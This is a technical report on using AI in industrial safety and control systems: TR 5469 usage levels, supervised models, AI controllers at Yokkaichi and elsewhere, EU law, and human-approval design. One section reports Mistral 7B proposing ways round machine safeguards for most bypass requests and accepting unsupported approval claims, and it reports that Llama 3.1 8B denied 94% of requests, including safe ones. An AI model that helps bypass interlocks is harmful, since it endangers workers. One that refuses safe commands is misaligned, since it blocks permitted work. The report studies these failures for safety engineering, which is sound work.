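| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example at the vessel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | In the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A trained model closes the feed |
| A2 | In the safety system, but can't make decisions automatically | A model warns technicians that a transmitter is drifting |
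| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool drafts the trip program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | An AI tool drafts the program for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI runs the feed valve and so changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it | AI forecasts sales on an isolated computer |

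TR 5469 sorts technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology requires additional methods as well. For class III, no adequate methods were known when TR 5469 came out. One product can contain technology from more than one class. The code libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

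| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

A machine-learning model could therefore, in principle, make the trip decision at level A1 if its developers can show that it is class II. At every level except D, the model must finish learning before it goes into service.

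TR 5469 gives guidance and sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

### A conventional supervisor over a learned model

Designers can surround a model with conventional equipment instead of trying to prove that the model is always right. In one arrangement in TR 5469, a monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs or unsafe outputs and switches to a simple back-up, which may just cut the power. In another, a conventional function limits the model's output to a safe range. A third uses several models that vote, preferably built by different teams with different training data, since models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

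A supervisor has to allow for the time the process takes to respond. If the pressure is rising by 5 bar a minute and the valve takes 20 seconds to close, the pressure rises another 1.7 bar while the valve closes. A supervisor that waited until 19 bar would act too late to protect a vessel that can withstand 20. But if the supervisor's limits are too tight, the model can add little to what the supervisor would do alone.

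What the model can do also depends on the arrangement. Suppose a model watches several measurements at the vessel, the ordinary 15-bar trip stays in place, and either the model or the trip can close the feed. The model can then start a shutdown but can't block one, so its mistakes add only false trips. However, one false trip every two years would still be ten times the vessel's limit.

If the model can instead veto the 15-bar trip, perhaps to prevent false ones, it holds a blocking power. If it wrongly vetoes 5% of real demands:

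PFD = 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.05 ≈ 0.052

If a model that is right 95% of the time can veto a shutdown, the safety function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1, and the vessel bursts 26 times as often. The model is therefore far too unreliable to block shutdowns, but it may be useful as an additional way to start them.

Supervision of an AI model works best when a conventional device, such as a pressure transmitter, can detect the danger, but the conventional trip already covers those cases. When no conventional device can detect the danger, the supervisor can't tell when the model has missed it.

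### Hazards that conventional sensors can't see

The case for AI in safety functions is strongest where the alternative is no detection at all. At Buncefield, tanker drivers and passers-by spotted the cloud of petrol vapour. A model trained on video images of vapour clouds might be able to detect one, which a fixed threshold can't do.

Such a detector could help without being very reliable. In the earlier fire and gas example, the detectors picked up 80% of leaks, and the chance of limiting the harm was 0.71. If a camera system caught half of the leaks that the other detectors missed, coverage would rise to 90%:

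chance of limiting the harm = 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.80

A detector that misses half of those leaks is far too unreliable even for SIL 1. But if the plant already meets its risk target without the detector, the company doesn't need to claim a safety integrity level for it. TR 5469 assigns usage level C to AI like this, which adds protection and isn't critical if it fails.

The argument fails if the company then removes some of the ordinary gas detectors to save money, because the camera would no longer be an extra and the company would have to show that the model was reliable enough to replace them. False alarms also matter more if the camera can trip the plant, because a model that mistakes steam for gas would stop production each time. Having the camera sound an alarm first would reduce lost production, but the protection would then depend on an operator responding.

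### Predicting where hydrogen will spread

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin give AI this kind of advisory role in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (October 2026). They designed a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. Hydrogen has no colour or smell and can burn at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air. Ordinary sensors show how much is present now but not where it will build up next. A detailed physical simulation could predict that but takes hours.

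Their system makes its forecast in two steps:

1. When any sensor first reads above 0.9% hydrogen, seven small neural networks watch the readings for ten seconds and estimate how fast the gas is leaking.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses that estimate to forecast the concentration around the space. It also gives a range for each forecast, to show how uncertain it is.

The researchers trained and tested the models on 22 experiments and 10 computer simulations of leaks in a 5.8-metre channel with 29 sensors. They say the trained model can't be applied directly to a ship's tank room.

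| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average error in the leak rate | 0.052 grams a second, when the average leak in the data was about 0.35 |
| Average error in concentration, given the true leak rate | 1.8 percentage points |
| Average error in concentration, using the estimated leak rate | 2.5 percentage points |
| Share of readings inside the model's 95% range | 99% |

The 2.5-point error is more relevant than the 1.8-point error given in the paper's abstract, because nobody on a real ship would know the true leak rate. An error of 2.5 points is large when the gas becomes flammable at 4%. The 95% range contains nearly all the readings partly because it is wide, averaging about 13 percentage points. That average includes readings far above 4%, so the range may be narrower near the limit.

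The paper defines error as the true value minus the prediction, so the negative average it reports would mean that the predictions slightly overestimate leaks. Yet it describes the result as a slight tendency to underestimate them, which would be the dangerous kind of error. The results also don't establish how many seconds of warning an operator would gain.

These errors would rule the model out as a trip, but a separate emergency shutdown system performs that function. It uses a conventional logic solver and closes the valves automatically when its sensors detect hydrogen at the flammable limit. The AI can only recommend milder steps beforehand, such as slowing the transfer or turning on ventilation, and an operator decides whether to take them. The AI can't start, block or end the shutdown, or change the shutdown's rules.

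Flehmig and colleagues therefore put the AI at usage level D. The AI is well separated from the shutdown system, although it receives copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings. But the AI is meant to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, and TR 5469 gives AI that "increases or decreases the demand rate" on a safety system as its example of level C.

Level C seems the better fit. The system would then have to stop learning before use, and a class II model would have to meet extra requirements. At level D, the system could keep learning in service, and existing safety standards would be enough whatever its class.

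Forecasts can affect the shutdown system indirectly even when the two are wired separately. If operators came to trust the forecasts too much and let twice as many leaks reach the flammable limit, the shutdown system would face twice as many demands. With the same probability of failure on demand (PFD), it would fail twice as often. Demands and failures could instead fall if the warnings led operators to act earlier.

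### Ladkin's criticism

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Peter Ladkin (2024) argues that TR 5469 starts from the wrong picture of AI. TR 5469 describes an AI system as a model that stores knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model, for example to make a prediction. In this picture, the algorithm is fairly ordinary software that engineers can check with existing methods.

This doesn't describe adaptive control, in which a neural network helps to steer a machine and may keep learning as it does so. One of Ladkin's examples is a 1990s NASA project that followed an airliner's loss of all its normal flight controls in 1989. NASA fitted an MD-11 with a neural network that turned the pilot's usual commands into changes of engine thrust. The network was part of the controller and commanded the engines, so a wrong output would make the aircraft do the wrong thing. Ladkin concludes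 that TR 5469 does not address the safety of such controllers.

Ladkin also objects that TR 5469 doesn't define "model" or "algorithm", and that international standards already contain several definitions of "algorithm". The published version does define "AI model", so the objection holds only for "algorithm". Parts of Ladkin's paper refer to a draft, which may explain the difference.

The main criticism applies less to a trip than to a controller. A model that uses sensor readings to assess whether a vessel is in danger is making something like a prediction, so the description in TR 5469 fits it reasonably well, but that description fits poorly when AI continuously adjusts the feed valve. Even then, Ladkin would put any safety function between the controller and the equipment it commands, which is close to the supervised arrangement in TR 5469.

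Ladkin suggests asking whether a model is accurate on the questions it will have to answer in the safety system, and whether it can give a chain of reasoning for its answers. The first test is useful for the hydrogen system because the model's accuracy near 4% is more informative than its average error over all concentrations.

Ladkin also notes that courts may treat even advisory standards documents as evidence of good professional practice. After an accident, a company that ignored TR 5469 might have to explain why.

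### The next editions

The third edition of IEC 61508, expected in early 2027, will deal with AI more directly. BSI, Britain's standards body, gives the draft's scope on a consultation page titled *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft covers class I software, and class II software when used with a new document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't extend this coverage to class III software, although the hardware that runs a class III model can still have a safety integrity level.

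National committees voted on a draft of the software part in an IEC consultation that closed on 16 May 2025. IEC then scheduled the final draft for 24 August 2026.

TS 22440 will turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements. Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Companies will use TS 22440 alongside the existing standards. Flehmig and colleagues describe it as still under development. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when ISO/IEC's comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

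If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer developers of class II systems to requirements that aren't yet final. Until then, developers can use the 2010 edition, the advice in TR 5469 and any other approach their assessor accepts.

### European Union law

Two EU laws deal with learned safety components, but in December 2026 their main requirements for them don't yet apply.

| Law | What it covers | Applies from |
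| --- | --- | --- |
| Machinery Regulation | Machines and their safety components | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Includes safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in products | AI safety components of certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Such a system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to produce that data as evidence for a year. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. It is less clear whether a model that stops learning before it goes on sale counts as self-evolving. The older Machinery Directive,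 which has no specific rules for machine learning, applies until January.

An amending regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The European Commission can instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

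Refineries aren't on the AI Act's list of critical infrastructure, but the product laws the Act refers to include pressure equipment law. A trip function based on machine learning and sold as a safety device for pressure vessels could therefore count as high-risk from August 2028 if the device needs third-party certification.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article doesn't require a person to confirm each action, so a trip function based on machine learning could still close a valve within seconds.

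The power to override is harder to reconcile with process safety because overriding a trip means blocking it, which IEC 61511 restricts. A company could satisfy both requirements by allowing overrides but restricting who can use them. It would also have to either close the feed to the vessel when somebody switches the model off or keep a conventional trip in service.

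## AI that runs the process or relays commands

A company can keep the conventional trip on its pressure vessel and still use AI elsewhere in the plant. A model might adjust the feed valve, advise the operator or write programs for the controllers. The model is not part of the safety system's trip logic, but it can still affect emergency actions in four ways.

| What the AI does | Who held this power before | What changes at the vessel |
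| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends a stop command | The operator, or the control system following a fixed program | The feed may stop although no measurement has passed a limit |
| Runs the process | The control system, with operators handling what it couldn't | The model's mistakes can push the pressure to 15 bar and cause a trip |
| Gives advice or ranks alarms | Engineers set priorities in advance, and operators decided what to do | The operator may miss an alarm that the model ranked low |
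| Writes control logic or trip settings | Engineers, with the company's approval | The model's mistakes can become the rules for every later action |

### A learned controller in a Japanese chemical plant

An AI model has been adjusting two valves on a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Before that, conventional controllers ran most of the process, but operators adjusted the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. They had to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

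Yokogawa, which makes the plant's control system, developed the learning method with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score for each result and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. The companies introduced the model in stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant, and the model learned there, where its mistakes could do no harm.
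2. They checked its outputs against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If its behaviour was hard to explain, they went back to training.
3. For six months, the model only proposed valve settings. Operators reviewed the proposals and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
4. The model then set the valves itself, within fixed limits.

The model controlled the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without an operator taking over. It replaced about 3,400 rounds of manual adjustments, at one round every 15 minutes. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the plant's existing interlocks stayed in place and that staff had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, an ENEOS manager said it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

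The model took over a routine job from the operators but not their authority to take emergency actions. It could still cause such an action if it let the column drift too far from its normal state.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they can "simply stop the AI" and return to normal operation. For these two valves, though, normal operation meant adjusting them by hand, because conventional automation had never been able to control them adequately. The fallback therefore depends on operators remembering how to do a job they may not have done for years.

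During the 35-day trial, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask if they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The AI kept running, and they came to trust it. In an emergency, such a call would waste time, so operators need to know in advance that they may switch the AI off without asking.

### How much four years of use can prove

All the evidence from Yokkaichi comes from companies with a stake in the result. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, and the accounts don't include how often operators stopped the AI or interlocks acted over the four years. The headline 40% cut in steam use is relative to manual control of one column's liquid level, and is not a cut in the whole plant's consumption.

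The accounts also differ on whether engineers updated the model after a shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The company's later case study describes a new version that started in April 2022, after what may have been a different shutdown. The difference matters for safety because a model that keeps working unchanged after a plant modification is much stronger evidence of robustness than one that engineers updated.

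Even a perfect four-year record would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a similar model controlled the pressure vessel's feed and caused no dangerous failure in four years. The highest failure rate r that is still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is:

e^(−4r) = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.75 a year

The vessel's design assumed 0.1 dangerous control failures a year. Showing that the rate is that low from operating experience alone would take about 30 years without a failure. A new conventional controller would need just as long, but engineers could also look up how similar controllers have performed elsewhere.

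The cautious solution is to assume that the AI will cause more demands and to strengthen the trip. If the company assumes one dangerous failure a year, the trip needs:

required PFD = 0.000002 ÷ (1 × 0.01) = 0.0002

That puts it in the SIL 3 range instead of SIL 2. The company would have to buy a better trip because of software that isn't part of the safety system.

An AI that saves energy may also run the process closer to its limits. If it held the vessel at 12 bar instead of 10, and a failure then raised the pressure by 5 bar a minute, the pressure would reach the trip point in 36 seconds instead of 60. Fixed limits on the model's outputs can prevent this if engineers base them on the same hazard analysis as the trip. At Yokkaichi, the model works within 5% of the target liquid level.

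### Google, Aramco and the products of 2026

In 2016, Google introduced an AI system that recommended cooling settings to its data centre operators, who found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controls the cooling directly.

Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how possible actions would affect energy use. It discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against safety limits that the operators set. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen actions against its own limits. If operators leave AI mode, conventional rule-based automation on site takes over.

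Gasparik and colleagues put the energy saving at 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later, though these are Google's own figures from 2018. The five-minute cycle also limits what the AI could do in an emergency. The vessel's pressure can go from normal to the trip point in one minute, so faster equipment would have to handle that failure.

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger project with the oil company Aramco. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to its existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. In early results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, but the detailed evaluation was still under way.

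| Site | What the AI controls | Published record | Fallback or backstop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google data centres | Cooling | In use for some months by August 2018 | On-site rules |
| Yokkaichi | Two valves on a distillation column | 35-day trial in 2022, more than four years of use by 2026 | Operators adjust the valves; existing interlocks |
| Fadhili | Acid gas removal | Commissioning announced in October 2025 | Existing control system and safety functions |

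On 19 November 2026, AI control became a standard function of Yokogawa's main control system, CENTUM, according to the company's announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the model runs in the same controller as the ordinary control loops and that operators follow it on their usual screens like any other loop. Le Fil IA is a French news site whose articles are written by AI agents, so these details need checking against Yokogawa's manuals.

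Putting the model on the usual screens is convenient, but operators can more easily forget which valves a learned model is moving. When the model can be switched on as a standard function, plant managers may also be tempted to skip the simulator and the six months of human review that came first at Yokkaichi.

### Official guidance on AI in control systems

The most detailed official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the agency published on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from seven countries. Three of its recommendations bear directly on emergency actions:

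- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They can invent plausible but false information, and they may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on their own.
- Companies should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- Any process that AI runs should be able to go back to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before that happens.

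The guidance is voluntary and asks companies to limit active control rather than ban it. Yokkaichi meets the recommendation on fallback, but nobody approves the model's individual valve movements. There is a reasonable case for this with two valves on one column, since operators watch the process, the model works within fixed limits and the trip is separate. The case gets weaker as AI takes over more of a plant, because the same operators have more to watch.

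The warning about safety decisions names language models, so it applies less clearly to a small reinforcement-learning controller. CISA notes that some controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as keeping equipment in a known safe state. CISA also counts some fixed-rule safety systems as AI, so a warning against all AI in safety decisions would have ruled out existing trips.

NSA (2025), summarizing the guidance, advises putting a human in the loop for critical decisions. For an AI that stops the feed, this works only if the danger develops slowly. When the vessel fails quickly, an operator has no time to review the AI's reasoning, so the conventional trip has to act without the operator or the AI.

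CISA also recommends logging an AI's actions under an identity that no person or other machine uses. This would address one of the problems at Bayer, where operators used bypasses while logged in as their supervisors. If an AI agent works under an operator's login, investigators may not be able to tell whether the agent or the operator closed a valve.

### AI that can press the stop button

An AI with an operator's permissions can usually stop equipment as the operator can. In June 2026 Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, a control platform whose AI agents act "on behalf of the operator" when something abnormal happens. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live proof of concept at the petrochemical company Borouge's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell and its customer describe potential gains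 in efficiency and reliability, but their claims about this demonstration are not evidence that the agents handle emergencies well.

An AI agent's permissions determine what it can do in an emergency. An agent that can close a vessel's feed valve to correct the pressure can also stop production, and one whose account includes the shutdown command can trip the vessel. A company could accidentally grant that command by copying an operator's account for the agent.

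Plants share the power to start a shutdown more freely than any other, but giving it to an AI agent is still risky. An agent that checks the vessel every minute makes about 525,600 decisions a year. The vessel's specification allows one spurious trip in 20 years, so the agent could wrongly trip it only once in more than ten million decisions, even if nothing else ever caused a false trip. Stopping is also the wrong action for a reaction that becomes dangerous halfway through, so the agent has to know what stage the process has reached.

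People can also give commands through a language model. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) describes a system that lets a person change settings on a spray-coating machine by typing requests in ordinary language. The system has no safety check between the language model and the machine's controller, although its designers note that they could add one.

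### The same command in two machine states

In November 2026 Taukoor and colleagues tested whether language models can judge when a machine command is safe. In one example, an operator asks to set a machine's speed to 100 revolutions a minute. The machine has a light curtain, a sensor that uses light beams to detect anyone reaching in. The model should allow the command if the beams are clear and the other conditions are met, but deny it if something is blocking a beam, because the machine must then stay at zero speed.

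The words of the request are identical in both cases. A model that sees only those words can't get both right, except by luck. Suppose it answers "allow" with probability q. Because it receives the same input each time, q is the same in both cases:

- With the curtain clear, it is right with probability q.
- With the curtain blocked, it is right with probability 1 − q.

The expected number of right answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2, whatever q is. A model that always gives the same answer gets exactly one right. If the two answers are independent, the chance of getting both right is q(1 − q), which is at most one in four.

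The researchers built 15 such pairs, based on a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In 12 of them, the two cases differ in only one measurement. A model scored only if it got both cases in a pair right. They tested four models first with the command alone, then with the machine's safety rules added, and then with its current state as well, such as whether the curtain was clear.

| Model | Pairs right out of 15, command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
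| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

None of the models could reliably tell the cases apart without being given the machine's state. The three isolated successes came from random variation between runs. Three models improved when given the state, but Llama still denied 94% of all requests.

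Given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small denied everything, so neither could distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden this, because the models scored 34% and 66% across all 50 test cases. Those scores differed only because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones.

These are small models that anyone can download, and the researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would perform. The missing-information limit applies to any model, however capable, until it gets the missing information. A better model might detect that it hasn't received the light curtain's status and request it, but this test didn't allow that answer.

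Having the right information at one moment isn't enough either, because a person can reach through the curtain half a second after the model has checked it. Taukoor and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the controller's own interlocks, which check the curtain continuously. A short program that applied the machine's rules got all 15 pairs right, though this result is partly circular because the same rules defined the right answers. Still, it suggests using the language model to interpret the request and a fixed rule to decide whether the machine may carry it out.

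In another part of the study, the researchers asked Mistral 7B to turn requests into machine commands and refuse unsafe ones. It still proposed an action for 66 of 87 requests to get around a safeguard. It also did so for all ten requests that claimed, without evidence, that somebody had given approval. The researchers didn't carry out the commands or check that they would have worked. Even so, a company shouldn't accept a typed claim of approval in place of the key or password on a bypass switch.

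Filters that screen text for harmful content don't solve the problem. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers had labelled harmless. Neither filter had access to the machine's state.

### Advice and alarm ranking

Vendors also sell AI that leaves the action to a person. In September 2026 the US company ControlRooms launched agents that learn the normal pattern of thousands of measurements and warn of departures before conventional alarms sound, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) reports a similar product from the control-system maker Emerson. The vendors claim that these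 tools help operators solve problems sooner.

Earlier warnings help only if most of them are real. Suppose a plant has 12 real upsets a year and the AI catches 11 of them, but also gives one false warning a day. The operators then receive 376 warnings a year, of which about 3% are real, and they may soon stop checking them.

When a model ranks alarms, operators can miss one at the bottom of a long list almost as easily as one that somebody has silenced. Ranking alarms as they arrive also overrides the engineers' priorities without anyone approving the change.

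In the earlier example, the response to an alarm worked about 90% of the time. If the model also hides the vital alarm one time in ten:

chance that the response works = 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.81

The response now fails 19% of the time instead of 10%, so the company can no longer claim that the response reduces risk tenfold.

The same model could still be useful during an alarm flood, when, by Swain and Guttmann's estimate, an operator misses any particular alarm about a quarter of the time. If the operator responds correctly to 95% of the alarms that the ranking shows, as in the earlier example, they would respond to the vital alarm about 86% of the time (0.90 × 0.95), compared with 75% without the ranking. On these figures, the company should use the ranking only during floods and keep the most important alarms on a separate display that the model can't reorder.

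At Toledo, a model that ranked alarms well might have grouped the repeating ones so that operators could see the others. But a model that classified the most frequent alarm as a nuisance would have hidden the best clue to the cause.

Operators who rely on AI can also become a weaker backup to it. CISA warns that people who depend on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed. The operator and the AI are then no longer independent safeguards.

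### AI that writes the control program

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen proposed giving AI a much larger engineering role in *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*. An AI agent would work out what an automation task requires, write the control program, test it in a simulation, install it and later revise it. The program itself would be conventional, so fixed logic would still drive the motors and valves. The researchers describe direct real-time control by AI as too risky.

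The researchers demonstrated the idea on a small sorting line. An agent using the language model DeepSeek V4 received a written description of the task, wrote a program and installed it on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They then asked the agent to change the program so that the line could sort several types of product. Both versions worked without anyone intervening after the request.

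The sorting line consisted of three coloured LEDs, which stood for the conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. Nothing moved, so a faulty program couldn't have injured anyone. The demonstration shows that an agent can write and install a simple control program, but it doesn't test whether the agent can do so safely for a process that can explode.

A program with fixed logic behaves predictably, but the logic can still be wrong. If an agent sets the vessel's trip point at 17 bar instead of 15 when writing the program, it will trip at 17 bar every time. In the version with several products, the program's decisions also depended on a learned vision model that identified the product.

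Liu and colleagues acknowledge that language models can produce false information and that such errors could cause physical accidents. As one remedy, they suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets stated requirements. This would catch a program that departs from a 15-bar requirement but not a requirement that is itself wrong, and the agent could introduce that error because it also interprets the requirements in this proposal.

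Having a model write ordinary control programs may still be safer than letting it move the valves directly, because engineers can read and test a program before it runs. But this helps only if they do so before the program is installed, and in the demonstration it was installed without that check. An agent that can also load programs into a safety controller has the power that the Triton intruders gained, so it should only be able to draft a change until the company approves it.

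### AI in the hazard analysis

AI used in a hazard analysis can affect a trip years before anyone programs the trip. The vessel's 15-bar limit came from such an analysis. If an AI tool drafts the analysis and leaves out a cause of high pressure, the plant may never get the protection it needs.

Siddique argues in *The Competence Shadow* (2026) that reviewing an AI's draft can make engineers worse at finding what is missing from it. They tend to think within the draft's categories, spend most of their time checking what it contains, and doubt their own ideas if the AI hasn't listed them. Managers may also shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes.

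Siddique models this with invented but plausible numbers. An engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards, and the AI finds 65%. When the engineer reviews the AI's draft, the three mental effects reduce the engineer's ability to find what the AI missed to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168 of its normal level. Having only 60% of the usual time reduces it further:

share of hazards found = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

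In this model, the engineer and the AI together find fewer hazards than the engineer alone. Other ways of dividing the work do better:

| How they divide the work | Share of hazards found |
| --- | --- |
| An engineer works alone | 85% |
| The AI drafts and an engineer reviews | 68% |
| The AI only formats and cross-references the engineer's work | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
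| An engineer drafts and the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Nobody has measured these effects in safety engineering, and the comparison isn't entirely fair. The 88% comes from three engineers and the 68% from one. The 90% doesn't account for time pressure, although Siddique says it still applies to the engineer's draft. If time pressure cut the engineer's own share of hazards found by 15%, the result would fall to 81%, below that of an unhurried engineer working alone.

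The ranking also depends on how good the AI is. Under Siddique's formula, an engineer reviewing an AI's draft does better than one working alone once the AI finds about 84% of hazards by itself. The paper gives this threshold as 74%, but its formula and numbers don't produce that figure. Siddique cites a 2025 study in which only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that four language models generated for hazard and operability studies were valid. Newer models may do much better, but it is hard to check whether one has passed the threshold because no complete list of a plant's hazards exists.

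The practical advice is more reliable than the percentages. If engineers write their own list before seeing the AI's, the AI's list can add hazards to theirs without narrowing their thinking. For the vessel, the team could finish studying "more pressure" and then ask the AI which hazards the team had missed. This takes longer than reviewing a draft, but a missed hazard can leave a vessel without a trip for decades.

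### When an approver is really deciding

Companies often respond to worries about AI by having a person approve what it proposes. That person may only be passing on the AI's decision, even though they formally have the power to start an action or change a rule.

The approver needs to see the relevant facts. The proof about the light curtain also applies to people, because an operator who sees a request for 100 revolutions a minute and an "approve" button, but not the state of the curtain, can't tell whether the request is safe.

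Operators also need time to use those facts. Checking an AI's diagnosis against the feed flow takes about five minutes. In the vessel's slow failure, the operator has 20 minutes between the alarm and the trip, which is enough time to check. In the fast failure, the operator has 24 seconds, so anyone who approves a shutdown in that time has accepted the AI's diagnosis without checking it.

Operators also need to be realistically able to refuse. During the six-month review at Yokkaichi, they were probably making real decisions, because they had about 15 minutes between adjustments, knew how to set the valves themselves and had to type in each setting they accepted. In the 35-day trial that followed, they no longer approved each setting but could stop the AI, and some phoned to ask before stopping it.

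In routine use, nobody at Yokkaichi approves individual settings. People set the model's limits in advance, much as they would set a trip point. This can be more honest than asking an operator to click "approve" 96 times a day, but it makes the choice of limits and the separate trip more important.

A company could test the operators who approve an AI's proposals with the method that Taukoor and colleagues used on language models. It would show an operator the same proposal in two simulated plant states, one in which the proposal is right and one in which it is dangerous. An operator who approves both would get no credit for the pair. The plant's operating records can't replace this test, because a year without a rejected proposal could mean either that the AI was always right or that nobody was checking.
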